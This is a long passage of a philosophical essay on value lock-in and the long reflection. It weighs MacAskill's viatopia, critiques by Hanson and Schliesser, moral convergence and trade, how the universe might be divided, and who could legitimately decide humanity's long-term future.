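An open society can reduce r by putting some things beyond its own power to change. The German eternity clause, which no parliamentary majority can amend, is one attempt. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas. He thinks complete laissez-faire would fail because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the rest. He suggests, for example, an international rule against any country becoming too populous, similar to laws against monopolies.

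The Corwin Amendment and the eternity clause both try to stop later majorities from changing something, so permanence alone can't be what was wrong with the amendment. It would have protected slavery, a practice that might be, and was, a moral catastrophe, and prevented its opponents from ending it through federal law. The eternity clause mostly protects people's ability to object to their government's actions and to replace it. That is a good reason to entrench procedures for correcting mistakes before entrenching anything else.

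Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that democracies already have procedures for correcting mistakes. Voters who see that things are going badly can remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and long-lived dictators could entrench bad ones. They also point out that nobody can lock in values without first becoming dominant, which elections, the separation of powers and individual rights make harder.

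But voters are much better at noticing harm to themselves than harm to others. Many of the possible catastrophes on Williams's list have victims who can't vote, such as animals, foreigners and people not yet born. Enslaved people couldn't vote either. Elections can leave an atrocity in place for centuries even if they correct a failing economic policy within a few years. A society that wanted to discover its moral errors would therefore also need people who were free to speak for those without votes.

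New technology may require entrenching more rules. Goldstein and Salib imagine a democracy in which each AI system has a vote. Copying an AI is cheap, so whoever could buy the most computing power could create enough voters to win every election. They suggest excluding AIs that only do what their owners want, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or limiting how fast AIs can multiply. They think many such rules would need constitutional protection. They also mention requiring new AIs to have basic liberal values. That would go much further than the other proposals, because the first generation would choose what later voters believe, as Lewis's Conditioners did.

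### Can a short list avoid becoming a creed?

Suppose the founders fix only some basic rights, free debate, and everyone's freedom to leave their community. Humanists, many religious believers and many utilitarians could accept this list for their own reasons. Its supporters might say the list isn't a creed, because it leaves people free to choose their own.

Rights are the hardest to keep neutral, because the founders have to decide who holds them. A permanent right to own animals as property would protect animal farming even if it turned out to be a catastrophe, much as the Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery. The founders could instead let later generations extend rights to new groups but never take them away. That seems wiser, but if one generation gave the vote to every copy of a mind, later generations could not undo this, even if one person had made a billion copies to control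 elections.

Free debate is easier to defend, since people can use it to argue that free debate is a mistake. But even if they convince everyone, they can't act on their conclusion, because the founders have fixed the rule. A community that regards blasphemy as a grave wrong would have to tolerate it forever.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues against any world government on the grounds that freedom to leave is worth little without somewhere to go. A singleton could let communities within its territory live under different laws, but nobody could leave the singleton itself. Children couldn't leave their communities on their own, so the founders would have to decide how much every child must learn about the world outside.

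So even the short list is a choice of values. It places individual freedom above obedience and inherited custom, and some people will reject it for that reason. But under the short list, critics can go on looking for errors, including errors in the list, whereas under a full creed, such as a fixed religion or utilitarian code, people may lose the means of discovering that it is wrong. This difference matters if we are probably making mistakes we can't see.

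The founders could also make the list hard to repeal without making it permanent. Suppose repeal requires a majority in three votes in a row, held ten years apart. A panic would probably pass before the third vote, twenty years after the first, but a real moral discovery should last. If each vote independently had a 20% chance of going against the list, the list would last 50 years on average if a single vote could repeal it, and about 1,550 years under the three-vote rule. That is a long time for a constitution but very short compared with a million years. Founders who want openness to last that long must either make the list much harder to repeal or trust each generation to keep choosing it, so the paradox remains.

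### Hanson on world government

Hanson objects that the long reflection would need a very intrusive world government. Most changes that transform a society come from many small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades the results are too hard to reverse, as in Williams's example of towns built for cars. Preventing such changes for centuries would require supervising far more of life than preventing a nuclear war would.

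Hanson also thinks the long reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it. The long reflection would then have produced the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. In his 2022 review, Hanson adds that any central power strong enough to promote deliberation and restrain competition could also entrench values, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

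Goldstein and Salib also point out that an economy growing by 3% a year will be about 370 times as large after 200 years, so a society can't spend two centuries preparing for that change unless it first prevents the growth. If reflection instead means the arguing, voting and trading that citizens of free countries have done for centuries, it isn't clear what its supporters want to add. Goldstein and Salib consider a third version, in which a superintelligence does millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. People might then have to obey conclusions they found absurd, or they could treat them as advice and perhaps ignore them.

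Ord calls Hanson's target a "straw man". He says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over, and that they want to delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or the settlement of the galaxy. This answers much of the objection, since medicine could still improve, cities could change, and people could get richer during the reflection. Society would also keep changing in ways nobody had chosen.

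But Ord's version would still need a powerful enforcer. A single group that built a superintelligence or left for another star could defeat the purpose of the reflection, so someone would have to stop every such group for thousands of years. An authority that could do this would come close to being a singleton. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises a similar objection, which it credits to Hanson and to Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. To make itself safe, humanity may first have to settle the questions it meant to leave for the reflection. For example, it might need a permanent world government before it had worked out whether one was a good idea.

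Hanson also doubts that deliberation by experts has changed people's values much. If he is right, c in the model may be quite small. If c is 0.05 and d is still 0.1, a society with an even chance of having the right values would do better not to wait, because waiting would lower that chance from 50% to 47.5%.

### Schliesser on conflict and conscience

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in a series of posts on Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill's account of how moral change happens. He doesn't discuss the long reflection by name, but his objections apply to it. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, and his hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose neighbours thought him eccentric. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, points out that MacAskill's book never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian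 Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. In his view, MacAskill credits moral persuasion for a change that also took revolution, war and payments to slaveowners.

MacAskill acknowledges that a full history would include countless acts of resistance by enslaved people. He concentrates on the Quakers because people have resisted slavery wherever it existed, so resistance alone can't explain why a successful campaign arose in Britain when it did. This is only a partial defence, because even if persuasion was the new factor, it may not have been enough by itself. American slaveholders heard the arguments for decades and went to war rather than give way.

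This matters for a period in which humanity is supposed to be safe from calamity. If the authorities could prevent every war, they could probably also prevent every revolt. Anyone they wronged would then have to rely on argument, and the authorities might not listen. In another of his posts on Crooked Timber, Schliesser observes that the Hundred Schools of Thought, which MacAskill admires as a time of open debate in ancient China, coincided with the Warring States period. He notes that diversity may have sources other than war, such as the division of labour. But he thinks anyone who values diversity should study the institutions that prevent empires, and that MacAskill mostly neglects them.

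Schliesser's other objection, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), concerns conscience. He borrows an idea from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that our basic interest is in not being forced to take part in things we find repugnant, and that being able to choose our own goals matters less. MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory. Schliesser replies that a society that really accepts deep moral disagreement must also tolerate closed-minded people, including those who think moral exploration is dangerous. Many people would find human enhancement repugnant, for example, and if a movement promotes it in the name of progress, he expects indignation and then political resistance.

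The short list can accommodate some of these people. A monastery could refuse to debate anything without breaking a rule, as long as its members let others talk. Accommodating such people becomes harder when the reflection ends. If humanity then acts as one on its conclusions and fills the galaxy with enhanced or artificial minds, those who find this repugnant will belong to the civilisation that did it and be unable to leave. To respect their consciences, humanity would have to act on different conclusions in different places or limit some of its plans.

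### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea called viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is already heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody knows yet what that future would look like. Society can prepare for a good future without knowing its details, just as a teenager can see that a good education will help before she knows what career she wants. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

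MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. Other reformers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many enormous problems will come at once and people will need a way to decide which to tackle first.

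To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, things people want whatever else they want. A society with almost any aim would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

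His wording has also changed. In an earlier definition, quoted in *Why Viatopia is Important*, viatopia was a state in which society "can guide itself" towards near-best outcomes. The 2026 definition requires society to be on track for them. A free and wealthy society that could reach an excellent future, but probably won't, would meet only the earlier definition.

Goldstein and Salib examine a more exact version, in which a society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals that could try to seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of success, and a successful coup would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. A liberal society would certainly achieve 45%. If a failed coup is worth nothing, attempting one has an expected value of 10%, yet it offers the only chance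 of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's view recommends.

MacAskill could reply that the threshold only determines what we call a society, and that we should still prefer the option with the higher expected value. The threshold is also a poor guide because a society can meet it without having the low risk of catastrophe on MacAskill's own list. If extinction is worth zero, a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would just meet it.

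Viatopia answers part of Hanson's criticism. It doesn't require halting growth or keeping society unchanged for centuries, and a world of many independent countries might qualify. But keeping many futures possible still means stopping people from closing them off. If one country could claim most of the galaxy by launching its probes first, someone would have to prevent the launch.

It does less to answer Schliesser. Almost everyone wants to avoid war, but a community that values obedience to tradition may not want anyone to encourage its children to question their values. Such a community could accept the first half of MacAskill's list and reject much of the second. His list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, and those most likely to want to overturn them are the people who never accepted the second half.

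## Whether reflection would converge, and whether rival values could share the future

A society that keeps its options open, as in MacAskill's viatopia, still has to reach a good outcome. It could do so if most people came to agree on what is valuable, or if those who still disagreed divided the future between them.

### Losing a single value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that leaving out one part of human values could make the future worthless even if every other part survived. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or loves anybody, so it spends eternity in an illusion. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so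 nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it will exist only if someone who values novelty and consciousness works to create it. He regards boredom as an accident of human evolution, and thinks a machine with a different goal would explore just long enough to find a good option and then repeat it.

*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile when people write them down, but fairly robust once they are complete. Suppose U measures everything we care about, and a machine maximizes U plus some other quantity W, which ranges from 0 to 1. The machine will never give up more than one unit of U, because no gain in W could make up for it. If the best possible world scores 1,000 on U, the machine's world will score at least 999. This argument covers small additions to a complete set of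 values, but Yudkowsky was worried about omissions. A commenter on the post points out that people can produce plenty of something without aiming at it, as they do with carbon dioxide. That helps only if the missing value is a by-product of pursuing the values that remain.

### Parfit's hope

In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit claims that nearly all of us would hold similar moral beliefs if we knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest.

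Part of Parfit's case is that three rival traditions are closer than they look. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three support the same principles, and compared their followers to people climbing one mountain from different sides. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose reply appears in the same work, doubted that the traditions converge in this way, and thought that each captures something important that a merger would lose.

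Parfit, a moral realist, thought that if careful people still disagreed deeply under ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that any of us can recognise moral truths. But even if he was right about which acts are wrong, people could still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. Two people could accept all his principles, yet one might want to fill it with a few long-lived scholars and the other with trillions of short, blissful lives.

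### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, asks how good the future will be if humanity survives. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse measure futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 a near-best future, or "eutopia".

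They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live almost exactly as they like, war has ended, animals hardly suffer, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Most of us would call this close to ideal, but it might have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. The inhabitants may own conscious machines whose lives could have been much better. If they give the machines votes, the machines may soon outnumber them, and something distinctively human may disappear. People may also spend their time badly because they are wrong about whether only pleasure matters or friendship and learning matter too. Often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

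One explanation for this fragility is that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten factors, each measured from 0 to 1, and a society scores 0.8 on each. Its future is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the ideal. To reach 50%, it would have to score about 0.93 on every factor, and to reach 90%, about 0.99.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a version with five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, but one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

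The model assumes that a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. If value were the average of the ten factors instead, the society that scored 80% on each would get 80% of the value. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, because nothing else matters much if nobody is there to experience it. It seems less plausible for diversity. If free and happy people were all rather alike, we might think their world had lost some of its value, but not nearly all of it.

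### Moral views on which the argument fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few of the likely futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

Classical utilitarians, for example, think that twice the resources can produce about twice the value, without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using every galaxy could still fall far short, because the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have done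 it, but they think minds very different from ours might be capable of much better experiences.

The argument fails if there is a low upper limit on the value humanity can add and goods cancel out bads before the limit applies. Common-sense utopia could then be close to the limit, and a larger or more refined civilisation would add little. This fits many people's intuitions, since hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

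But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens is almost a straight line, so someone with this view should act much like a utilitarian.

Suppose instead that the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and that goods and bads count separately, each with its own limit. If one star system full of good lives takes us more than halfway to the upper limit, one star system full of misery takes us more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if just one part in 10²² of it were bad.

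The view is easygoing only if goods and bads cancel first, and it then has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would total zero and so be no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a reason to doubt the view. They also think it may favour human extinction, since a small chance of an enormously bad future could outweigh a large chance of a good one.

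Some people escape the argument in other ways. Someone is easygoing if they only want their family and friends to live well and the rest of the future not to be terrible. Berlin would have objected to the scale itself, because he thought our values have no common measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set aside views that can't rank every pair of futures, but don't call them unreasonable.

People who aren't sure which view is right have to decide how to weigh them. Suppose you give equal credence to three views, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them but only 0.0001 on the third, which sets no upper limit on value. The average is about 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this difference should probably count for more on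 the view without a limit, which would lower the figure.

In the EA Forum's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren. A future worth a tiny fraction of the ideal could still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known.

### Agreeing on the right view and acting on it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but there are thousands of aircraft because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim at the best futures in the same way. For that to happen, most people with power would have to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it isn't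 what they now expect. Someone who only wants to help the poor would keep pursuing that goal even after learning that something else matters more.

A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought convergence so likely that even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want bliss and people who want achievement may choose very different lives. People also conform under pressure. After years of pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation in 1890 and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people haven't reflected for long, so their values may still move far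 apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress isn't much better evidence. We judge it by values that the same history gave us, so it would look like progress wherever it had led. Much of it also happened because the victims of injustice organised and protested. Animals and people not yet born can't do that, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

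Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people would have to want their advice. A politician usually picks advisers who share her outlook and asks them how to put it into practice. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but there is little evidence of this among billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a return of 5%, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. In future they may also find new things to want, such as collections of galaxies.

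If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for people to converge on, but most people may find them alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may refuse to listen to arguments that would change what they want, as some of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the arguments and act as before.

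If antirealism is true, motivating people to pursue the right values is less of a problem. On one common version, the right values for you are those you would hold after reflecting in a way you endorse, so they are closer to what you already want. But different people have less reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and what size of mind produces them most efficiently. People may also disagree about how to reflect, such as when to trust an intuition over a simple theory.

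Sharing evidence would reduce some disagreements about values. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same prior probabilities can't knowingly go on disagreeing about how likely something is. People who wanted to do whatever was right might therefore come to agree on how likely each moral theory was. But Aumann's result requires a shared starting point, and for an antirealist, different starting points are a large part of the problem.

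Yudkowsky, who expects humanity's extrapolated wishes to cohere, hopes for something like agreement among humans after enough reflection, even if aliens and AI systems wouldn't agree with us. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this human-only agreement is less plausible than it seems, because what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one narrow target. If reflection did lead people to the same precise view, the cause would probably also affect other minds, as unusually strong arguments would, or experiences so good that anyone who has them comes to believe they are good. This reasoning assumes a narrow target. If easygoing views are correct, people would need to agree only roughly, and shared human preferences might be enough.

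### Moral trade

People who never agree might still make a deal. Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" when each person makes it because they think it improves the world. For example, Bob might start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter.

The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose environmentalists mainly want to preserve life on Earth, and utilitarians want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds. Of their 100 points, the environmentalists give 99 to Earth and 1 to everything else. The utilitarians give nearly all of theirs to everything else, because Earth is a tiny part of the universe.

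| Division | Environmentalists' points | Utilitarians' points |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets half of Earth and half of space | 50 | 50 |
| Environmentalists get Earth, utilitarians get the rest | 99 | Almost 100 |

Even a small minority could do well. Suppose the utilitarians start with only 1% of everything, so they have 1 point and the environmentalists have 99. If the environmentalists take the whole Earth and a tenth of space, they get 99.1 points and the utilitarians get about 90. But the environmentalists could insist on keeping 98% of space, which would leave the utilitarians with 2 points. Both sides gain from either trade, but how much a minority gains depends on its bargaining power.

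Two groups might also find a use of resources that satisfies both. If one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Advanced AI might help people find and enforce such deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity is most likely to reach a mostly great future if some people converge on the correct values and trade with everyone else.

### Where trade fails

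Trade does much less for groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If one group wants every galaxy for bliss and another wants every galaxy for temples to its god, neither gains by swapping galaxies. Groups with similar values may find it harder to trade than groups with very different ones. Two groups that worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about forests.

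This kind of conflict could become more common, because once rich people have satisfied their ordinary desires, their remaining desires may be insatiable. A deal made early, while most people would still be content with long and comfortable lives, might therefore leave more for everyone else than one made after they had started wanting galaxies.

Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and a unit of bad cancelled a unit of good, the value of the future would fall from 100% to 98%. If bads weighed a hundred times as much as goods, the value would be negative (99 − 100 = −1%). Even threats that nobody carries out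 can do harm, because people with good values may lose resources to extortion.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out threats, trade could produce a mostly great future on all the views they consider, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. But they admit they haven't studied threats closely, and threats aren't easy to define. A law against threats would have to distinguish them from ordinary refusals to help, and from requests for money by people who will be sad without it.

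Trade also requires that somebody with the right values has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct view. If ten people chosen at random control the world, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them holds it. With 10,000 people, the chance is more than 99.99%. People who seize power aren't a random sample, so the chance for a small group could be higher or lower. But dispersed power isn't always enough, because a majority might ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though some people value the experiences very highly.

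In a forum post about the essay, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5–10% of the best feasible one. He had put the figure below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, and raised it mainly because some people may converge on the right values and trade with the rest. He leaves aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls "a big caveat".

A participant in the discussion thread asked why anyone should aim at eutopia if we will probably miss it. He suggested improving society step by step, as a crew might improve their ship without having a destination. Moorhouse replied that he hopes the two approaches will lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He also accepts that the action with the highest expected value isn't always right, for example if it is a desperate gamble. The questioner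 thought this was a good answer but recommended the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal, in which case the two approaches would conflict.

### What a division of the universe would settle

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the value of a divided future could fall between excellent and worthless. They criticize Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, which tells altruists to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The principle makes most sense if nearly every future is either very good or close to worthless. But suppose the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones, and people who choose the best uses control 30% of the universe. The future would then be worth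 about 30% of the maximum, and giving those people another 1% of the universe would add about 1% of the maximum.

MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from terrorism but make the whole future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. Forming the government would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government, yet maxipok recommends forming it. Bostrom offered the principle only as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it, but supporters of a singleton need to show more than that it would prevent extinction.

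The number of groups also matters. If millions of independent groups each held some territory, the good and bad ones might largely average out, so most of these futures could be worth about the same. It would then be hard for anyone to change the total value after the division, though the average would still depend on who received territory.

Dividing the future would let people live by different creeds, but someone would still have to decide how to divide it. If whoever reaches a star first may keep it, most of space will go to the people most willing and able to grab it. If everyone alive gets an equal share, some will waste theirs or use it to do harm, and people born later will depend on what others give or sell them. Some environmentalists would reject any division, because they want most of the universe left as a nature reserve.

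Owners could trade afterwards, so how people use each galaxy could still change, but the first division would determine who had something to trade. If defenders have the advantage in space, those who started with nothing couldn't take a share by force either.

Some values would also have to apply everywhere. If owners could do anything within their own territory, one might create billions of suffering minds, perhaps to extort resources from neighbours who cared about those minds. Preventing this would take an authority that could enforce a ban on cruelty in every territory. If no rival could displace that authority, it would be a singleton, even if it left nearly everything else to the owners. Without such an authority, owners would have to rely on treaties and defences, which might not stop a determined extortionist.

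Division also does little for people inside each territory. The owner of a galaxy could fill it with loyal copies of himself, like Carlsmith's dictator, and a religious community could raise its children never to question its faith. The territories might differ from one another for millions of years while each territory's values stayed fixed.

Dividing up space could satisfy some people whose hopes for the future conflict. Moorhouse distinguishes those who want the future to stay recognisably human from those who hope that worthy successors, perhaps AI systems, will replace our values with better ones. The first group could keep the Earth and some nearby stars, and the second could send its successors further away. That would work if the first group only wanted a human civilisation to survive somewhere. If they thought every galaxy without human values was a tragedy, both groups would want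 the same galaxies and would have little to trade.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space, so that the first division of those resources doesn't happen by default. The ban would give people longer to work out a fair rule, but the countries and companies most likely to win a race would have the most to lose by waiting.

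## Who would decide, and whose consent would count

Somebody has to decide how to divide the galaxies, or which creed, procedure or list of rights to make permanent. In a post on Crooked Timber, Schliesser accuses MacAskill and the longtermist movement, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, of acting as humanity's legislators without its consent. He adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values came from conquest, and that this should have made MacAskill warier of the whole project.

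MacAskill can partly reply that publishing an argument isn't legislating, since readers can reject it, and that he wants to delay lock-in. But some of his later advice invites the charge. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that new space laws could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks its supporters could probably get it in "without much pushback". The clause might be good, and it would give more countries a say. But if it matters as much as he believes, the public should understand its purpose before legislators pass it.

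### Six possible deciders

A company that built the first superintelligence might decide by default. It would have to choose whom the system obeys or which written principles it follows, and its board would probably settle any case that the principles left unclear. MacAskill thinks the system's labour might soon make up more than 99% of the economy. The board could then hand power to a parliament, but that too would be the board's decision. The company could defend its authority by saying that it made the system, understands it better than outsiders do, and is legally responsible for it. But being responsible for a product doesn't give a company authority over people who never bought it. The company's engineers would also lose influence, because their ability to refuse to work for a company they distrust will matter much less once AI does the engineering.

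A democratic state has a better claim to decide, because its citizens can vote its leaders out and its courts can overrule them. But an American government that fixed values for everyone would have no mandate from the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States. It might also lose its mandate at home. MacAskill fears that democracies could become autocratic once their governments no longer need people to work or fight.

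A company or a state could therefore end up under one person's control. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives several reasons to expect that person to choose badly. People who win absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A sole ruler also has no critics to answer and nobody with different values to trade with. The claim about character is based on past dictators, who mostly rose through intrigue and violence. Someone who took power with AI might need technical foresight more than cruelty, so their character is harder to predict, but even a kind ruler would lack critics and trading partners.

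MacAskill would prefer an alliance, even if it included only the United States and a handful of other countries. The members could restrain one another, and each might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. He compares 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made other countries more willing to join. But membership would depend on bargaining power, so the Netherlands might get a seat because chip factories need its machines, while Nigeria, with about 13 times as many people, might get none.

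A world vote would give every adult an equal say, whether Nigerian or Dutch, which no other decision-maker could claim to do. But a majority could permanently ban what a minority values most, and the result might depend on the voting method. Suppose 40% of voters want charter A, 35% want B and 25% want C, and supporters of B and C all like A least. If each voter names one charter, A wins, although 60% of voters like it least. Under approval voting, which lets people support more than one option, B would beat A by 60% to 40% if C's supporters also backed B. MacAskill thinks approval voting is far better than naming one option, but notes that voting systems are very hard to change because any change shifts power. A poor method adopted for the first world vote might therefore last.

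A randomly chosen assembly could study the question for years, which billions of voters can't do. Nobody could campaign for a seat, so ambitious people would have no advantage. But people outside the assembly wouldn't have chosen its members and couldn't remove them, and luck could decide the result. If 48% of the world favoured a proposal, its supporters would have about a 10% chance of holding a majority in an assembly of 1,000. That risk might be tolerable if the next assembly could reverse the decision, but not if the decision would last a million years. An assembly of 100,000 would almost eliminate it, but its members could hardly hold a discussion.

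An AI judge could perhaps talk to everyone on Earth at length and weigh their answers. It would have no family to enrich, and it might reason better than any human. But the people who trained it would influence how it weighed those answers. MacAskill doubts that companies will build AIs that are uncertain about ethics and try to do whatever turns out to be right. He expects them to prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. Such a judge would favour whatever opinions were respectable when its developers trained it. An AI adviser would be less dangerous than an AI judge, because people could hear its objections and still decide for themselves.

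### The boundary problem

The organisers of a world vote would first need a list of voters. Political theorists call the question of who belongs on such a list the boundary problem. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a vote can't settle it, because we would first have to know who may take part in that vote, and so on without end.

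*The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) gives the example of Northern Ireland. Voters there and in the Republic of Ireland approved the 1998 peace agreement in referendums, but Great Britain didn't hold one. A unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, while an Irish nationalist would have called that electorate arbitrary. Both could have been sincere democrats, and another vote wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

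A common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Goodin pointed out that this can be circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a rich country votes on whether to give a tenth of its income to a poor one. If it refuses, nothing changes for the poor country, so its people seem to have had no right to vote, though they had a great deal at stake. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which gives nearly everybody a say on nearly every question. A rival principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey the decision. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the best version of this principle depends on the first one.

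The political theorists Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl concluded that democratic theory can't solve the boundary problem. Arrhenius is more hopeful. He distinguishes democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from the methods we use to approach that ideal, such as voting. We may be able to use the ideal to decide whom to include even if we can't decide by voting. Under a singleton, the ideal would fairly clearly include all living people, because the singleton's decisions would affect all of them and they would all have to obey. Most boundary disputes today are about geography, and these would disappear. It would be harder to decide whether to include future people, animals and digital minds.

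*Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) collects several papers on these cases. In one, Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person, with more votes the more that person has at stake. Suppose one policy would produce 10 billion future people with a welfare of 100 each, and another would produce 2 trillion different people with a welfare of 1 each. If a good life is better for someone than never existing, the first group's angels have 1 trillion votes and the second group's have 2 trillion. The second policy wins, although the lives it produces are barely worth living. It would win even if it cost each of 8 billion living people 90 units of welfare, because they would add only 720 billion votes to the other side. Arrhenius shows that this system always ranks outcomes by their total welfare, as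 utilitarians do.

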